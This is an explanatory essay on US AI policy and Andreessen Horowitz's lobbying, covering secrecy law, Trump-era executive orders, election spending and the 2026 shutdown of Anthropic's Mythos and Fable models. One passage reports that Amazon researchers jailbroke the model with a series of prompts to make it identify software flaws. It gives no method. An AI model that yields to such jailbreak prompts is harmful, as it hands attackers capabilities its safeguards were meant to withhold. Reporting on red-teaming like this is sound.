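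Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it replaced in 1954. The law restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to decide to classify it. As written, the law applies even to someone who works out a bomb design alone at home.

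Whether the Constitution allows this is still uncertain. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government relied on a specific law to seek an order against publication, and a federal judge granted it. Almost six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court decided whether the judge had been right.

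No similar law covers AI. Ordinary classification rests on a presidential order, which in 2024 was Executive Order 13526, signed by Barack Obama in 2009. It lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it, and only if they can describe the damage disclosure would do. They may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security".

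The protection for basic research is weaker than it sounds, because officials could easily argue that AI is related to national security, and a president can rewrite the order without Congress. The requirement that the government own or control the information is a more serious obstacle to classifying AI research. Classification binds people who receive secrets from the government, such as employees and contractors. A new order could have classified the work of federal laboratories, but it would not have given the president authority over independent discoveries by a mathematician at Stanford or a startup in San Francisco.

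One law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, does let officials make private work secret by ordering a patent applicant not to disclose an invention. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested. The act covers only patent applicants, and AI researchers mostly publish their methods as papers or keep them as trade secrets.

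The government tried hardest to control published mathematics in its long dispute over encryption. Until the 1990s it treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the licence requirement violated his freedom of speech. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

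The government did win a case in 1996, when a judge upheld its refusal to let the engineer Philip Karn export a disk of encryption code, although it had let him export a book with the same code printed in it. Model weights may have less protection than either the disk or the book. A court might not treat publishing them as speech, because a file of several hundred billion numbers mainly makes a machine work, whereas a paper on linear algebra communicates ideas to people. Andreessen and Horowitz call both the weights and the equations mathematics, but a law against publishing a dangerous model's weights would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a law against publishing the equations.

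A president acting alone therefore could not have made AI mathematics a state secret. He could have classified the government's own research and restricted exports of model weights, as Biden did with weights. He might also have tried to treat posting weights online as an export, though BIS would have had to abandon its exemption for published material and defend the change in court. He also could not have banned AI startups. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information from companies, but it does not let a president decide which companies may exist. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Biden would have needed similar authority, and Republicans controlled the House of Representatives in May 2024.

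Andreessen could reasonably reply that officials had hurt the crypto industry without any new law. In December 2024, after a lawsuit by Coinbase, a federal banking regulator released letters in which it had asked banks to pause their crypto business. Officials could have put similar pressure on cloud providers that rent computing power to AI startups. But no such letters about AI have come to light, and any company that received one would have had good reason to complain once Trump was in office.

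AI and nuclear secrecy did have one real connection. In the October 2024 memorandum, Biden told the Department of Energy to test whether frontier models could reveal nuclear weapons information, and to recommend steps to protect the data that the Atomic Energy Act restricts. If a model could work out a bomb design by itself, the "born secret" rule might apply to its answers, and conceivably to its weights. No court has considered this. Biden had already told the department in the executive order to develop tests for nuclear threats from AI, so his officials were familiar with the subject by May.

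### What the officials may have meant

Andreessen's later accounts are easy to explain if officials were describing a real plan for Biden's second term. After Biden withdrew from the election on July 21, his staff had no second term to prepare for, so the lack of a draft law from that autumn is weaker evidence against such a plan than it would otherwise be. NTIA had also kept open the option of restricting model weights.

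But the plan would have had to exist in May, when NTIA was preparing its advice against restrictions, OMB was looking for ways to attract small suppliers, and the antitrust agencies were turning their attention to Microsoft and OpenAI. Someone senior would have had to tell two investors about a policy that large parts of the government were working against, and that Altman, who stood to gain from it, had apparently never heard of. This is possible, since factions within an administration do keep things from one another, but it is hard to believe when no document supports it.

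Officials' expectations about costs explain more. Sullivan and Buchanan both talked about how expensive frontier models were, and Buchanan thought the expense would push AI towards big companies whatever the government did. An official with this view could have told Andreessen that only two or three companies would matter and still sincerely supported everything in the order's competition section.

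An attempt to reassure him could also have caused a misunderstanding. Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that the duty to share safety tests "only applied really to the top couple labs". An official speaking to an investor worried about startups would naturally have said that the government meant to regulate just two or three companies. Someone who already expected a cartel could have taken this to mean that no others would be allowed. There is no evidence that an official put it this way, but it would explain the number and the talk of direct regulation.

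Neither kind of misunderstanding easily explains the most threatening lines, in which officials say that they will not permit startups or that the days of releasing code are over. Those lines are missing from press reports of the July podcast, so Andreessen may have added them as he retold the story. Or he may have heard them from one official with stricter views than the administration's. Klein said in the same interview that he had heard the position Andreessen seemed to be arguing against from people in the AI safety community, but not from the Biden administration. Gladstone's report shows that such views were circulating. A single outspoken official would explain why no other investor has reported the same message, but would not explain why Andreessen described several very senior people taking him through their plans.

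Most likely, officials predicted that costs would leave only a few frontier developers, at least one official made a careless claim about the government's powers, and Andreessen interpreted the two together as a policy. New documents could overturn this explanation. A draft bill, transition memo or briefing note that limited the number of AI developers would show that there was a plan. Meeting notes that recorded a discussion of training costs would suggest that officials were making a forecast. Internal comments on NTIA's report showing that one office argued for a ban on open weights and lost would support the idea of a dissenting official and might identify the office.

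The government holds most of those papers, and the White House's share will stay closed until at least 2030. But if Andreessen and Horowitz heard that the government meant to abolish a large part of their business, they probably wrote to their partners about it that week. They could publish any such messages at any time.

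## The firm's position after the election

Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed a replacement, with David Sacks, his new adviser on AI and crypto, beside him. The Information reports that Trump asked whether the order would take the country "to the forefront", and Sacks answered, "Absolutely." For more than a year, federal policy stayed close to what Andreessen and Horowitz had asked for. But in June 2026 the government made Anthropic take its two most capable models off the market, which the Biden administration had never done to any company.

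### Allies in the White House

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance made the capture argument at an AI summit in Paris, saying that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks has described warnings about AI as part of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

The firm also had former colleagues in the administration, including Sriram Krishnan. He joined a16z as a general partner in 2021 and left in November 2024, a month before Trump named him a senior adviser on AI. He helped draft the administration's AI strategy and a later order against state AI laws, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). He was friendly to the firm but had not been its AI lobbyist. At a16z he had worked on social media investments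 and led a London office that invested in crypto, and Sacks recruited him to the administration.

According to the Revolving Door Project, Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending "half" his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, advising on appointments and policy. He later joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In spring 2025 he gave $3 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump committee.

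The administration published its strategy, the AI Action Plan, on July 23, 2025. Its three goals were faster innovation, more data centres and power plants, and American leadership abroad. It also encouraged open-weight models, as a16z wanted. But Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on the plan in the White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that his contributions had covered the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Officials who began to worry about those risks in 2026 could therefore find some support for their concerns in the administration's own plan.

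### One national rule

By 2025 a16z was mainly asking for laws that punish harmful uses of AI without regulating model development, and for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," Andreessen wrote on X that November.

This extends his 2023 point about compliance costs to differences between state laws. A startup that sells software online may have customers in 30 states within a month, and if each state requires a different audit or disclosure, the startup needs a lawyer to keep track of them all. The argument is good against state laws that cover small companies, but much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly exempt them. a16z lobbied against SB 53 and helped narrow the RAISE Act.

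The effect of preemption also depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress passed a strong national standard, startups would have one set of rules and the public would keep its protection. If Congress overrode state laws on model development and accepted a16z's view that the law should leave development alone, model development would be almost unregulated.

Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws he considered too burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by the Revolving Door Project, a16z helped influence the order's contents.

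A week later the firm had its own proposals for Congress, led by child protection and national security (The Daily Upside, *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*). Both have bipartisan support, so they were a sensible place to look for votes. They also went beyond the 2024 agenda, which had no proposals for protecting anyone from AI. Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, described the firm that February as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. They saw the push for a federal standard as part of the firm's plan to keep its influence after Trump leaves office.

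The firm spent $660,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate it would spend about $2.6 million in a year, compared with an average of $2.1 million a year from 2023 through 2025. It paid five outside lobbying firms $385,000 that quarter, which the $660,000 may already include. A former White House official told Bloomberg that Collin McCune, a16z's chief lobbyist, had a veto over any proposal on AI. The administration's actions over the following months make that claim hard to believe.

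In Illinois, two groups with ties to a16z took opposite sides on SB 315, a bill similar to the RAISE Act. An affiliate of the firm's main AI political committee supported the bill, while the American Innovators Network, a coalition that includes a16z, criticised it. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck, suggested that a16z was hedging. Alternatively, the committee's other donors may have wanted the bill more than a16z did.

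### Leading the Future

That committee, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

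The Revolving Door Project lists $25 million from Andreessen and another $50 million from a16z. These figures probably overlap, since election filings in 2024 attributed the firm's gifts to Fairshake equally to its two founders.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The two networks fought hardest over the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second, but this was only a limited success for Leading the Future because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

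The general election on November 3 went worse. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate, by Stan's count. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." In North Carolina, the network had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary, but she lost in November, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

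Crypto, the firm's other cause, did no better in its most expensive race. By July, a16z had given $47.5 million to Fairshake and its affiliates for the 2026 elections. Crypto committees spent more than $64 million, nearly five times as much as on any other race, trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio, but he won. White counted twelve competitive races that had drawn crypto or AI committee money and had a result by the next morning. The committees' side had lost nine of them.

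These results are easy to overinterpret. Many of these candidates probably lost because they were Republicans, since Democrats also won Senate races that night in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, and Republicans with money from the AI safety side lost too. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, where it could earn a member of Congress's goodwill without changing the result.

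The ballot measures on AI data centres are better evidence of the public mood, because voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million.

### How the government came to restrict models

The administration's first big confrontation with an AI company was over the terms of a Pentagon contract and had little to do with safety testing. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out a few uses of its models, including mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use". On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The administration also tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", a label it normally applies to suppliers it thinks a foreign adversary could exploit.

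Then Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited access to about 50 organisations. When Anthropic wanted to raise the number to 120, the White House objected. Some officials were trying to get Mythos into more government agencies, while others were still working to remove Anthropic's models from them. In May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a formal review of new models before release.

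Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that officials drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, and executives were already on their way to the ceremony when he postponed the signing. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called him to object. Kahn does not name Andreessen or Horowitz among those who lobbied Trump, although Andreessen sits on the board of Zuckerberg's company.

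Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, with the 90 days cut to 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under Executive Order 14409 (White House, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can voluntarily let the government examine a covered model before they give it to other partners, and can work with officials to choose which partners get it early.

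Biden's threshold was a published amount of computation, so any startup could calculate that the rule did not apply to it. Under Trump's order, a company may have to ask the government whether its model is covered. Testing what a model can do is still a better guide to its danger than measuring the computation used to train it, and officials have a reason to keep some cyberattack tests secret. But a small company is less likely than OpenAI to find out informally what the threshold is.

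Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the order as proof that opponents of regulation were still in charge. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, welcomed the limits but warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the review process could become "a de facto gatekeeping regime that favors incumbents".

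Ten days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the government had used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public. The company could not tell which customers were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone.

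The cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had used a series of prompts to make the model identify some software flaws, and Amazon told the government. Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the research, who said the prompts were the kind a defender would use and called the response "a complete overreaction". Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. Sacks said Anthropic had put its consumer product's availability ahead of safety. The government published no evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether it knew of something worse.

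By June 26, OpenAI was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of American companies at the government's request. On June 30, Anthropic announced the end of the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, eighteen days after they began.

### Whether voluntary testing had become licensing

The best-known argument that it had is Ball's essay of June 26. When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that companies would not really be free to refuse, and he took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made the same prediction in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

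Ball argued that once the government has shut down one company's model and asked another to hold one back, any developer with a model of similar ability will ask permission before releasing it, whatever the wording of the order. But nobody, including the administration, knew what would make a model safe enough, and an official who approves a dangerous model will get more blame than one who delays a harmless one. Ball therefore expected the government to refuse every request until it had a safety standard.

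He thought this would be expensive as well as unfair. A developer earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors match it, so each week of delay reduces what it can earn back. Investors were also building data centres on the assumption that American companies could sell AI to the whole world rather than only to a hundred approved customers.

The argument has some problems. The government shut down Fable under export control powers it already had before the June order. Meta had reportedly infuriated the administration by refusing to let officials examine its models, so at least one large company still thought it could say no. Ball's prediction also proved too strong, because the government lifted the controls on Fable four days after he published his essay, before finishing the formal process. And Ball was about to join OpenAI, which wanted to release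 GPT-5.6. He disclosed the move in the essay and discussed it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

But he was right about the main point. A company that needs an official's approval before selling a product is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. In some ways it is worse off, since a licensing law would normally set out the requirements and allow an appeal. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the controls on Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime".

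Ball proposed that private auditors, possibly licensed by the government, should check whether the largest labs follow their own safety plans. He also wanted Congress to turn the California and New York transparency laws into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had just published the Great American AI Act, a draft bill with a similar design.

At the end of July the administration was close to issuing its voluntary framework for reviewing models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The June restrictions did not become a lasting ban, and as of December 2026 the public can use Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both more capable than the models the government held back. But the government has shown that it can turn off a frontier model in an afternoon, and developers have to consider that when they plan a release.

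### What Andreessen has said about it

In March 2026, soon after Trump's order against Anthropic, Andreessen remarked that people had changed sides in the argument over government control. He was partly right, since people who had wanted the government to supervise AI companies were defending one of them against the Pentagon, and many who had feared control of AI under Biden supported it under Trump.

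But someone can want safety laws that apply to every developer and still object when the government punishes one supplier over contract terms. Someone can also oppose safety laws and think the Pentagon should decide how to use the software it buys. A real change of sides would be harder to explain in June, when the government restricted what a company could sell to the public.

Techdirt wrote in May that Andreessen had recently been telling podcasters he was glad Biden's "ruinous" attacks on AI were over and unlikely to return. The June measures made that look premature. Around the time of the Fable suspension, Andreessen published a satirical post about AI regulation. According to a summary by Coinlive, a crypto news site, he joked that today's AI regulators would have banned the horse-drawn carriage, and wrote ironically about the order, safety and large compliance industry that regulation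 would bring. The summary includes no criticism of Trump or of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who had signed the letter to Anthropic.

By the end of June, according to Ball, Andreessen was blaming people who had warned about AI risk for the government's reaction. On this view, years of alarming talk had taught officials to panic. Ball disagreed, arguing that the administration was responding to what the models could do, and that the warnings had been meant to prepare the government so it would not overreact later. He put more blame on people who had told officials the risks were imaginary, citing as an example a draft order leaked in late 2025 that called catastrophic risk a "purely speculative suspicion".

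Ball has the stronger argument here. The officials who restricted Mythos and Fable had not spent years reading essays about AI risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for instance, was worried about banks. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos may have influenced them, but Amazon's researchers and the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, could see its abilities for themselves.

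On June 29 a16z published a conversation between Andreessen and Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The firm's summary in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar 2026) lists regulation among the main barriers to progress and export controls among the topics, but does not mention Fable or Mythos. Andreessen was evidently still complaining about AI regulation while Trump was restricting models, though he did not openly blame the president he had supported.

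### The charge of inconsistency

Techdirt made the charge three times in two months. In *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*, published in May, it contrasted the planned review with the voluntary testing agreements of 2024. It also quoted Andreessen's claim that Biden's approach would impose "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists". After the Fable shutdown, it pointed out that Trump had done what his supporters in venture capital had only imagined Biden doing. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* began its version with Andreessen's 2023 manifesto. ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.)

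| Measure | Date | What it asked of companies | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 30, 2023 | Reports on the largest models, including test results | No |
| AI Safety Institute agreements | August 2024 | Voluntary early access for testing | No |
| Trump's Executive Order 14409 | June 2, 2026 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Not on paper |
| Directive to Anthropic | June 12, 2026 | No access for foreign nationals | Yes |
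| Request to OpenAI | June 2026 | GPT-5.6 for a small group of companies only | A request, but OpenAI complied |

The comparison mostly supports Techdirt, although Techdirt was wrong to call Biden's order purely voluntary. Only Trump's government stopped a release. Mowshowitz, who takes AI risk very seriously, wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #2* that the shutdown was "far out of bounds of what safety advocates have dared propose". That slightly overstates the difference, because the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 could have withdrawn a company's licence.

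The shutdown also hurt the companies a16z says it speaks for. Startups that had built their products on Fable lost access to the model on a Friday evening. When OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a few approved American companies, everyone else had to compete using an older model. This is closer to the future Andreessen warned about in 2024 than anything in Biden's record. But Andreessen had predicted that the government would protect the leading AI companies, whereas Trump restricted their products, which gave competitors time to catch up.

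The best defence of the firm is that the models had changed, since nobody in 2024 had one like Mythos. Horowitz had argued that regulators should wait for real problems, so someone who agreed with him in 2024 could consistently support restrictions in 2026. But this defence also weakens the case for the firm's earlier campaign. The reports that Biden's order required could have given officials early warning, but a16z fought the order and Trump repealed it. Trump's officials then had to work out a policy in a few weeks, with few technical staff, when the dangerous model already existed.

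The defence also does not fit what Andreessen said in June, when he mocked regulators and blamed people who had warned about the risks. He would have had little reason to do either if he thought Mythos justified the restrictions.

It is also possible that the firm objected in private. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg persuaded Trump by phone to postpone the May order, and a firm with a16z's access could do the same. Companies that depend on an administration's goodwill often criticise it privately. No reporting has shown that a16z did so, but private calls would probably go unreported. If McCune really had a veto over AI proposals, he either chose not to use it in June or had lost it by then. The second seems more likely, because Sacks had stepped back from daily work, Krishnan was about to leave, and Lutnick and Bessent were making the decisions.

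A June 29 Techdirt article described the response from Andreessen and Horowitz as "crickets". That is inaccurate for Andreessen, who had been criticising AI regulation that month. Either man could also dislike the June restrictions and still prefer Trump because of tax, crypto or state AI laws. Neither has publicly withdrawn his support for Trump, but that is no evidence that they approved of what he did to Anthropic.

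The criticism applies better to Sacks. In May he opposed voluntary testing because it might slow releases, and in June he defended an order that stopped a release completely.

### Open weights and agreed limits

The Fable shutdown also revived the debate over open-weight models. Chinese developers released two strong open models within days, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that export controls could delay the spread of such abilities but not confine them to one American company. In July, Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, matched the best American models.

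American companies drew opposite conclusions. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models help defenders and American developers, and asked Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to support a public letter in favour of them. Three days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which Chinese developers use to learn from American models. He did not ask for a general ban on open weights. Zuckerberg replied on July 28 that giving everyone powerful AI was the best protection against control by a few companies and governments.

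Huang and Zuckerberg's position is close to the one a16z has held since 2023. But the capture argument poorly predicts which side each company took. Google and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so by that argument they should have welcomed restrictions on free competitors. Yet Huang sought their support for open weights, and OpenAI publicly backs investment in them. Amodei's proposals would have helped Anthropic against Chinese rivals, as Andreessen would expect, but they would also have subjected Anthropic to mandatory tests, a month after the government had shut down its best product.

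The dispute is hard because nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights, a problem SB 1047 raised in 2024. At the time, this was mostly a worry about future models. An open model with the cyberattack skills of Mythos would make it an immediate concern, and the American government would struggle to do much about one published in China. A16z can fairly say that restricting American open models would not remove the Chinese ones. That is a reason to strengthen computer security quickly, but it does not show that every American model is safe to publish.

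In the autumn some people in the industry began to discuss a direct limit on capability. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that it was a main topic at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and researchers, where many people were alarmed by a recent security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explained that a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit.

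Brockman made this proposal after helping fund Leading the Future alongside Andreessen and Horowitz. Someone can support a national law and lighter regulation while also wanting a limit on superhuman AI, but the two goals are in tension. An agreement among the leading companies on how capable their products are allowed to be is also much closer to Andreessen's "OPEC of AI" than Biden's reporting rules were.

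Whether it would protect those companies depends on how it worked. A cap on the most advanced systems would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic first and let smaller developers catch up. But if proving that safeguards are adequate costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a startup that reached the limit might have to stay there while OpenAI moved past it. A16z's argument about fixed costs, which mostly did not apply to frontier safety rules in 2024, would then apply to this one.
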